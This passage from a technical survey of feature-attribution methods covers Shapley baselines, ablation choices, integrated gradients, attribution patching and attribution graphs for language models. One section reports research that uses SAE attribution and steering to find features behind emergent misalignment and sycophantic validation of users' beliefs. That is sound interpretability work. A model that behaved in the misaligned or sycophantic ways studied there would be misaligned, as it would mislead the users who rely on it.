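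Conditional Shapley also has a problem with sparse data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven got credit too. When measurements are precise, a patient may not share even one value with any other patient. Every coalition except the empty one then matches that patient alone, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same share, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to produce this result. Treating nearby values as equal prevents it, but the shares then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

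Random baselines also require choosing whether the stand-ins for several missing features all come from one example or each come from a different one. Suppose a model multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. At (1, 1), each feature gets ¼ of a unit of credit if the stand-ins come from the same example and ⅜ if they come from separate examples.

### The dispute over correlated features

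Suppose a model's output is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. The values 0 and 1 are equally common, and the input is (1, 1).

| Replacement | v(neither) | v(x₁ alone) | v(x₂ alone) | v(both) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

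Independent replacement draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so fixing x₂ leaves the average output at ½ and x₂ gets no credit. Under conditional replacement, fixing x₂ = 1 also makes x₁ = 1. This raises the average output to 1, so x₂ gets half of the credit.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's properties from the numbers given to an algorithm. The properties may be correlated, but a person can set one number without changing the others. The effect of doing so is the output averaged over the usual joint distribution of the other inputs, without conditioning on the one that was set. Since no change to x₂ can affect the output, x₂ should get no credit.

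This position reverses the original justification of SHAP, whose inventors defined v with conditional averages and used independent replacement only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues hold that independent replacement is the correct definition, and that changing the software to better match the original one makes it worse. Their experiments support this less than their argument does, because they used linear models and took the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the true attribution. Independent replacement came closer to this value, but it computes exactly this value for any linear model.

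Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional replacement. They object to independent replacement mainly because it splices examples together and runs the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. For example, a handwritten digit becomes a mixture of pixels from two digits, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary.

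They tested this on a task with a known answer. Each synthetic example had 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden binary value, but in 1% of the examples, called outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares of credit to those five features. Independent replacement failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Independent replacement failed because its splicing broke the correlations between features and so created new outliers.

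Their other argument is that independent replacement can give different explanations for models that behave identically on real data. In the copy example, the models x₁, x₂ and ½(x₁ + x₂) always give the same output. Conditional replacement explains all three alike, while independent replacement gives all the credit to x₁ for the first model, all of it to x₂ for the second, and half to each for the third. Frye and colleagues show how someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Under independent replacement, the credit given to sex dropped to zero, but under conditional replacement the two networks had similar explanations.

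Sundararajan and Najmi also use a fairness example to argue against conditional shares. An auditor checking that a model doesn't use a certain feature could rely on these shares and accuse a model that never reads it. Both methods give accurate results, but checking whether decisions correlate with sex requires a different method from checking whether the model reads sex as an input.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make this the basis for choosing between independent and conditional shares. In their first experiment, a linear model predicted whether borrowers would default, and simulated applicants changed up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that had the largest shares. The predicted risk fell much more when applicants chose features by their independent shares than by their conditional ones. This result was almost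 certain, because in a linear model a feature's independent share equals the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional shares recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over the group. Independent replacement can also spread credit if the model itself does, as happened when Chen and colleagues fitted a less sparse linear model.

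*Causal Shapley values* also use what is known about causes in the world. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the missing features should respond to an intervention on the present features, not just to an observation of them. If x₁ causes its copy x₂, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, so x₂ gets no credit. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit. Interventions on a transformer already work this way between layers. When a researcher changes an early feature and lets the later layers run normally, the later features respond as they would to any other cause.

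For features within one layer, mechanistic interpretability needs independent replacement, because it aims to find out which of several correlated signals the model uses. Strict conditional replacement would often defeat this aim, since all the activations in a layer come from the same prompt, and thousands of continuous values would usually be enough to identify it. Conditioning on the remaining features would then restore the removed feature's value, and every feature would get an equal share of the credit, as in the diabetes data. But independent replacement creates unrealistic combinations of feature values.

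### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information that later layers needed about the current input. *Spoofing* is the effect of false information from the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want a measure of importance to reflect deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

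*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that this is the same as deleting the component, because the residual stream is a sum. Zero ablation requires no data, but 0 may be far from anything the component normally produces. If an attention head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that vector, and removing it can damage the output for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Zero is a more natural baseline for sparse autoencoder features, since most of them are inactive on most inputs.

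*Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, which avoids the problem of the missing constant. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe it as replacing the component with a fixed bias, so it removes only the variation between prompts. As with noising, the component gets no credit for what the prompts have in common, so the result depends on which prompts go into the average. The average can also be a value the activation never takes. For example, if a feature's activation is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the others, its average is 5, and later nonlinear steps may respond to 5 differently than to either 0 or 10.

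*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt. The model really produces this value, but for a different input. Suppose a name mover head should copy "Mary" and its substitute comes from a sentence about Anne. The model loses the signal for "Mary" and also gets a signal for "Anne", so the measured damage includes spoofing. Taking the substitute from a matched prompt, as in noising, reduces this problem, but someone has to construct a match for each task, and the matched prompt may still contain information that helps with the answer.

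*Optimal ablation* is the method that Li and Janson propose. It replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with the activation set to a, intact model)],

where L measures how far the two models' predictions differ and the average runs over the prompts of the task. No other substitute that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random substitute does the average damage of the constants it might take, and this can't be lower than the damage of the best constant. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

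They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP layer at a time:

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with patching from matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage measured by the older methods is spoofing. The percentages can't exceed 100% by definition, but the size of the gap is informative because the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other substitutes do. Of the methods compared, optimal ablation produces the ranking of components that correlates best with matched patching's. This makes optimal ablation useful where nobody can construct matched prompts, though the agreement doesn't prove that either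 ranking is right.

Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance. If every prompt in a task has the answer "Rome", the best constant may push the model toward "Rome", and a component that normally retrieves the answer will look unimportant. Optimal ablation is also hard to use with Shapley values, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. Sixteen features would require up to 65,535 separate optimisations. Li and Janson had the same problem with search methods that test many candidate circuits one after another.

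The choice of ablation also affects judgments of whole circuits. To score a circuit, researchers ablate every connection outside it and measure how much the model's predictions change. Li and Janson used a search algorithm to find good IOI circuits for each type of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the circuit found with optimal ablation had 32% less error than the one found with matched patching, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resample ablation.

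Li and Janson also scored the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less error than the manual one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had about 85% less. For a second task, in which the model completes a year with a later one, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70% to 84% under the other methods. The manual circuits therefore look nearly complete or badly incomplete depending on the ablation method. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because the circuits came from careful study. The tuned constants may also be making up for parts that the manual circuits lack.

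The baseline can change where a fact seems to be stored. Earlier researchers hid the subject of sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by adding random noise to it, then restored a few layers at a time to see which brought back the answer. Li and Janson repeated this in the larger GPT-2 XL, using both noise and an optimal constant to hide the subject. The best group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with the constant. In the middle layers, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant, so the constant gave much more concentrated credit.

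### Activations the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later examined how often interventions create unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* starts with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point in the disc with the second coordinate of another can produce a point √2·r from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Resampling one feature while leaving the others in place combines values from different activations in the same way.

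They then measured three common interventions in real models. The first adds the average difference between two classes to an activation, and the second replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions encode a variable and swaps the values along them between inputs. All three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. The experiments didn't cover zero, mean, resample or optimal ablation. The SAE result is still relevant because the shift occurs before any feature is removed.

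Such a shift can be harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights map it to 0 and the output stays the same. But Grant and colleagues construct a small three-unit network in which the shift leads to a false conclusion. The network answers "class A" when any unit is active. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first or the second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input should change the answer to A. It does for one of the two types of class B input, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. An experimenter would see the expected answer and credit a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

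The damage can also fail to show up in the prompts the experimenter tests. In an extended version of the network, the altered activation still produces A in some contexts, but in others it changes the output to a third class, C.

Shapley calculations are especially prone to this problem because most of the coalitions they average over mix several original activations with several substitutes. For methods that learn their interventions, Grant and colleagues partly address it with a training penalty for moving away from natural activations that encode the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this shift without lowering the intervention's success rate. But a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, so they also recommend reporting the shift and testing each intervention in varied contexts.

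### Baselines for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids splicing because its path changes all the features together. With a black image as the baseline, the path runs through darker versions of the picture, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with pixels from the picture. But integrated gradients still needs a baseline, and if that baseline is black, black pixels get no credit, even when they make up the object in the picture, such as a black cat.

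Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee analysed this sensitivity in 2020. According to *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), they argued that each baseline encodes a different notion of a missing feature, which is a reason to use many baselines instead of one. The *expected gradients* method averages attributions over baselines from the training data, and is the gradient counterpart of Random Baseline Shapley.

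More than one baseline can meet the common recommendation that the model's output be near zero, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*. For example, the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and each starting point gives a different path. They propose using a set of baselines that correspond to Shapley coalitions, in which some patches of an image keep their actual content and the rest take a default value. Averaging over these baselines covers more of the combinations that the Shapley value considers, though it still requires choosing the default value.

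Martino and Tschiatschek define the reference as a model output that gives every class the same probability, which represents having no preference. They connect the actual prediction to it by the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns the predictions into points on a sphere, and the shortest path follows the great circle between them. The algorithm then changes the image step by step so that the model's predictions roughly follow this path, and adds up the gradients along the way.

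The researchers compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers. In one test, they revealed pixels in order of their attribution and checked whether the model's confidence rose in line with the size of the attributions. FRInGe had the highest average score on five of the six classifiers. A method based on blurring did better when only the order of the pixels counted, possibly because the test used blurred images.

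FRInGe still has a baseline in the input, which is the image where the algorithm stops. The attributions add up to the change in output between the original image and this baseline, and the model's prediction for the baseline may not be uniform. The stopping point depends on the algorithm's step sizes and on how strongly it smooths the image. The method would also need adapting for language models, since a uniform prediction over the whole vocabulary would give rare and common words the same probability. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that the reference could instead be a tie between two chosen classes. For IOI, that would mean equal probabilities for "Mary" and "John", or a logit difference of 0.

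### Which question each baseline answers

| What replaces the feature | Question |
|---|---|
| Its value in a chosen input or matched prompt | Why did the model produce this output and not the one for that alternative? |
| Independent draws from the data | How does the output depend on this feature when the missing features vary as usual? |
| Draws conditional on the remaining features | How much does this feature help to predict the model's output? |
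| Zero | What would the model do if this component didn't exist? |
| The mean | What does the component's variation across these prompts contribute? |
| A random activation of the same component | What happens if the component reports on a different input? |
| The optimal constant | How well could the model do without information from this component? |
| A path to a uniform or tied prediction | What moved the model from having no preference to this answer? |

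Whether spoofing counts as an error also depends on the question. The damage from an unfamiliar zero vector distorts a measurement of what information a head supplies. But someone who plans to delete the head from a working model needs to predict that damage too, so zero ablation is the right test for that purpose.

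## Estimating credit with gradients

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature, and Shapley values require runs for many coalitions. With an SAE of two million features, even ablating each feature once takes too much compute. Gradients take much less, because one backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, gives the slope of v with respect to every activation at once. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of an ablation, which is often a large change.

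### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* uses slopes to estimate what ablations would do. Let a be a feature's activation on the current prompt and b its baseline, and treat v as a function of this one activation while the rest of its layer stays the same. Taylor's theorem gives

v(a) − v(b) = (a − b)v′(a) − ½(a − b)²v″(c),

where v′ is the slope, v″ is the curvature, and c is some point between a and b. The left side is the noising effect. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the second. For a component whose activation is a vector, such as an attention head, it multiplies the change in each element by that element's slope and adds up the products.

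Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method in its denoising form, which takes the slopes from the corrupted run. Either form needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher scores. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient estimate takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

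The dropped term contains only the curvature in the feature's own activation, so interactions with other features in the layer cause no error. For example, we can write the AND game as x₁x₂ and the OR game as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with both features at 1 and baselines of 0. At (1, 1), both slopes are 1 in the AND game and 0 in the OR game, exactly matching the noising effects. Like those effects, the estimates don't add up to the total.

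Curvature causes a different kind of error. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of resetting x to 0 is also 0, but the true effect is 1. Attention heads can saturate in the same way. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a small change in that token's score barely alters the percentage, but a new query could send all the attention elsewhere. The estimate can also be too large. The function max(x − 1, 0) equals 0.1 at x = 1.1 and has a slope of 1 there, so the estimated effect of resetting x to 0 is 1.1, but the true effect is 0.1.

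The error depends on the square of the distance between a and b, which fits Nanda's results on IOI in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close to real patching for the outputs of individual heads and their queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and the first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the token vectors, which jump between words instead of varying smoothly.

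Nanda recommends using the method to find candidate components, which researchers should then test with actual patching. Researchers lose only a little time if an unimportant component scores high, but they may never check an important one that scores near 0. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure that cause such misses and proposed a corrected version of the method. Backup heads can also have misleading scores, because their behaviour changes sharply when another head fails.

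*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) applied the estimate to the connections between components. The estimate recovered circuits better than existing automated methods, which actually patched the activations. Approximate scores for every connection were apparently more useful than exact scores from a step-by-step search.

### Integrated gradients

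Flat regions mislead attribution patching because it uses the slope at only one point. *Integrated gradients* averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For feature i, with value xᵢ and baseline bᵢ,

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂v/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The shares add up to v(x) − v(b). At each step along the line, the change in v is the sum of the changes due to the individual features, and the integral adds up these changes over the whole line. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points, each of which requires one gradient calculation.

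The function v = min(1, x₁ + x₂) is a continuous version of the OR game, since either feature alone can bring v to 1. It is flat at (1, 1), so multiplying the gradient by the input gives both features 0 there. Along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), v reaches 1 at the halfway point. The slope for each feature is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so averaging the slopes along the line gives each feature ½, which is also its Shapley value.

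The two methods disagree on v = x₁x₂² at (1, 1). Here

IG(1) = ∫₀¹ t² dt = ⅓,

IG(2) = ∫₀¹ 2t · t dt = ⅔.

If each feature is either present or absent, this is an AND game, so the Shapley value gives ½ to each. The gradient times the input is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, although the true effect of ablating either one is 1.

| Function and input, baseline (0, 0) | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
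|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| x₁x₂² at (1, 1) | 1, 2 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

Integrated gradients is related to the Shapley value through the economics of cost sharing, where it is called the *Aumann–Shapley value*. Suppose we cut each feature into thousands of equal pieces and treat every piece as a player. If we add the pieces in random order, about the same fraction of each feature is present at any moment, so the features grow together along the straight line from their baselines to their actual values. Adding up the credit of a feature's pieces then gives its integrated gradient. The ordinary Shapley value treats each whole feature as one player and averages over paths that move one feature at a time from its baseline to its actual value, so it never uses intermediate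 values.

This explains the result for x₁x₂². The expression is a product of three factors, two of which are x₂, and integrated gradients in effect gives each factor ⅓ of the credit. Whether x₂ deserves the larger share depends on the intervention. Someone who adjusts features gradually may care that v is more sensitive to x₂, but the two features are interchangeable for someone who can only keep or remove each one.

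In the last row of the table, x₁ is the bottleneck, since raising x₂ above x₁ doesn't increase the output. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value divides it equally because the output is 0 if either feature is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Feng and colleagues compared the methods on small neural networks fitted to simulated data and found that the differences were not very large. Their functions had only five or eight inputs, so this is weak evidence of how much the methods would differ on a language model.

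### Why a straight line?

Any path from the baseline to the input gives shares that add up to the right total, so choosing the straight line needs a justification. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that averaging gradients along paths is the only way to satisfy efficiency, dummy, linearity (which extends additivity to weighted sums) and the requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same shares. They then argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally.

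*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found a gap in the first part. The claim relies on a theorem about dividing costs, which assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody pays a negative amount. But a neural network's output can fall as a feature rises. Without these restrictions, the axioms also permit paths that double back, for example by raising a feature past its actual value and then lowering it again. Such a path can give a feature a negative share even if raising that feature never lowers the output.

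Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative shares when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The only methods left are averages over paths that never double back. The Shapley value is one of these methods, so the repaired result gives no reason to prefer integrated gradients to it. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that some other single paths satisfy all the axioms, including symmetry, though the straight line is simpler.

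They also show that for a common class of functions, a tiny change in the input can change the shares disproportionately. For example, with the function min(x₁, x₂), all the credit goes to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1), though the inputs and outputs are nearly the same. The Shapley value gives about ½ to each in both cases.

### Credit for internal neurons

Integrated gradients was designed for a model's inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden neurons with a measure called *conductance*. As the input moves along the straight line from its baseline, the activation y of a hidden neuron changes too. The neuron's conductance is

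∫₀¹ ∂v/∂y · dy/dt dt,

which adds up the neuron's changes, each multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the neuron at that moment. The conductances in any one layer add up to v(x) − v(b), so each layer gives a complete division of the same total. Adding the conductances of neurons in different layers would count some effects more than once.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is the same as integrated gradients applied to the hidden neurons, following the actual path of their activations instead of a straight line. Conductance is therefore quicker to compute, because a researcher can record how each neuron changes between steps instead of tracing its dependence on every input. Lundstrom and colleagues use a related calculation to measure how much each neuron contributed to part of an explanation, such as the attributions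 in an image region that integrated gradients highlights.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places. On 100 images, removing filters in order of conductance changed the prediction after an average of 3.7 filters. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effects of removing filters one at a time, but the simpler product of gradient and activation had a correlation of 0.92.

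Dhamdhere and colleagues had expected this, since removing one filter at a time resembles measuring a slope. Conductance is designed to divide a total, which is different from measuring the effect of noising a single filter. In another test, they trained new classifiers on only the five highest-scoring filters for each task. Filters chosen by conductance averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap narrowed to 88% against 84%.

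### Attribution graphs

Estimates based on slopes would be exact if the model were linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a substitute model in which the direct effects between features are linear on a given prompt. They begin by replacing the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder uses its features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

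For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors on the chosen prompt as constants, so that the replacement's activations match the original's exactly.

Two nonlinear steps remain outside the MLP layers. An attention head adds up information from earlier tokens, weighted by an attention pattern that depends on the stream. The model also *normalises* the stream before each layer, dividing it by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the divisors at their values from the original run. A head's output is then a sum with fixed weights, and normalisation is division by a constant.

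The direct effect of an active feature s on a later feature t is now

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the combined strength of all the linear routes between them. The input to feature t is the sum of these effects. An *attribution graph* draws them as arrows that lead from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. As a division of credit for the input to t, this is an additive game, in which noising, denoising, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all agree.

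The agreement holds for only one step at a time. A feature stays at 0 until its input passes a threshold, so interactions return when an effect runs through several features. To score a feature's influence on the final output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow, rescale the arrows into each feature so they add up to 1, multiply along each path and add up the results. Because the signs are gone, two paths that cancel each other both count as influence. These scores are useful for deciding which features to keep in a diagram, but they don't divide v(N) − v(∅).

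Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against interventions on the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first changed the second. They also made the same changes to the substitute and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers, especially the differences in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause this. In the original model, a change that enlarges the stream also increases the divisor, which limits the effect, but the substitute's divisor stays the same.

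Freezing also removes any credit for deciding where a head attends. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omits the computation that identified that option as correct.

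The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which matters if a behaviour occurs because a feature has been suppressed. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names switch off features for being unable to answer a question. The error terms, which are constants that correct the transcoder's errors, are also unexplained. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

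### Credit for where a head attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation of attention. The query and key that a head compares are both linear functions of the stream. If SAE features describe the stream at the two tokens, the head's score for the match is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

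score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for constants and errors.

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending token, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the token it attends to, the d's are the features' directions, and W is the head's matrix. With baselines of 0, each term is an AND game. Dividing a term's credit equally between its two features would hide which features the head was matching, so Kamath and colleagues give the credit to the pair.

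This approach produces long lists, since 100 active features at each token make 10,000 pairs for a single score. But the largest terms were often easy to interpret. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for such names on the "Sally" token, but only in the input these heads used to compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

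In another case, Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads had higher scores when the colour matched the fruit, and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the stated one.

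To identify which attention heads carry each arrow in these graphs, researchers built the graphs from SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. Every effect between tokens then passes through a single layer of heads, but effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. The method also explains attention scores, not the attention itself. A head turns its scores into percentages that add up to 100, so a token can gain attention because other tokens' scores fell. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

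Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space shared by queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. An attention head gives a token a high attention score when the features of the query and the key align within these parts. Researchers can then attribute the scores to a few kinds of match instead of thousands of feature pairs.

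### OpenAI's search for features behind misaligned answers

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used simple gradient estimates to look for the SAE features that cause a model to misbehave. Earlier work at the company had picked out the features whose activations differed most between a misbehaving model and a normal one, but a large difference in activation doesn't mean that a feature causes the behaviour.

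They started with prompts to which a model sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, and collected pairs of good and bad completions of the same prompt. For each completion, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce if mean ablation removed a given feature from the prompt:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the completion is more probable. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and its activity makes the completion more likely. A feature that could cause the completion but isn't active gets a score near 0, which is the main difference from using the gradient alone.

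For each completion, Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens. They then subtracted the good completion's average from the bad one's, which removes credit for whatever the two completions have in common, such as their language or topic. They averaged these differences over all the pairs and selected the 100 features with the largest values.

The selected features were tested by steering, which means adding or subtracting one feature's direction during a run. The language model GPT-5 then graded the new completions. Subtracting a feature from the misbehaving model tested whether suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour, while adding it to a separate, well-behaved model tested whether it could produce that behaviour.

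They did this for two behaviours, using 35 pairs of completions from one model and 148 from another. The first model had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the top 100 features included more that could steer the model than a top 100 chosen by differences in activation, and their average effect was larger.

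The same feature ranked first in both searches. Its most typical texts were heated political arguments, and the words it promoted included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. It also steered a model toward each behaviour more strongly than any other feature they tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

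This is good evidence that gradient scores can find features worth testing among millions, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate shares of the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with one feature at a time, and the features outside the two lists of 100 could include strong causes that the estimate missed. They note that the estimate is poor where the slope changes a lot between the actual activation and the average, and suggest using integrated gradients there.

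Their formula can also count the same effect more than once. It measures how far the activation points along each feature's direction, without accounting for how much of this the SAE assigns to other features. Two features with nearly the same direction would both get almost full credit for a single effect. This matters little when listing candidates, but it means the scores can't be added up to explain the total.

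### SHAP scores for SAE features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared whole rankings of SAE features with the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2 small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews. They trained two *probes*, small classifiers that use the feature activations at a sentence's last token to predict whether the review is positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to divide credit for each probe's prediction.

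For the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical. For the neural network, the rank correlation was lowest between SHAP and gradient times input (0.42) and highest between integrated gradients and gradient times input (0.80). To measure the features' actual effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered GPT-2 with each of the 116 features and recorded the change in the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful").

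The attributions agreed much less with these effects. For the neural network probe, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the size of its effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the three methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 toward "wonderful" or "awful". Methods can therefore agree with one another without being faithful, which is unsurprising when they all explain the same probe.

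The failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed attribution over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the true difference is 0 and the sign of the measured difference is mostly chance. The probe's weights alone, which don't have this problem, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

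Attributions for single sentences predicted direction better than the averages did. They also seemed to predict the size of an effect better, but only because they reflect which features are active in the sentence. Among active features alone, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused a change in sentiment. They deleted a sentence's only emotional word or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then tested whether features whose activations had changed scored higher than randomly chosen ones, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one and is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's logits moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions.

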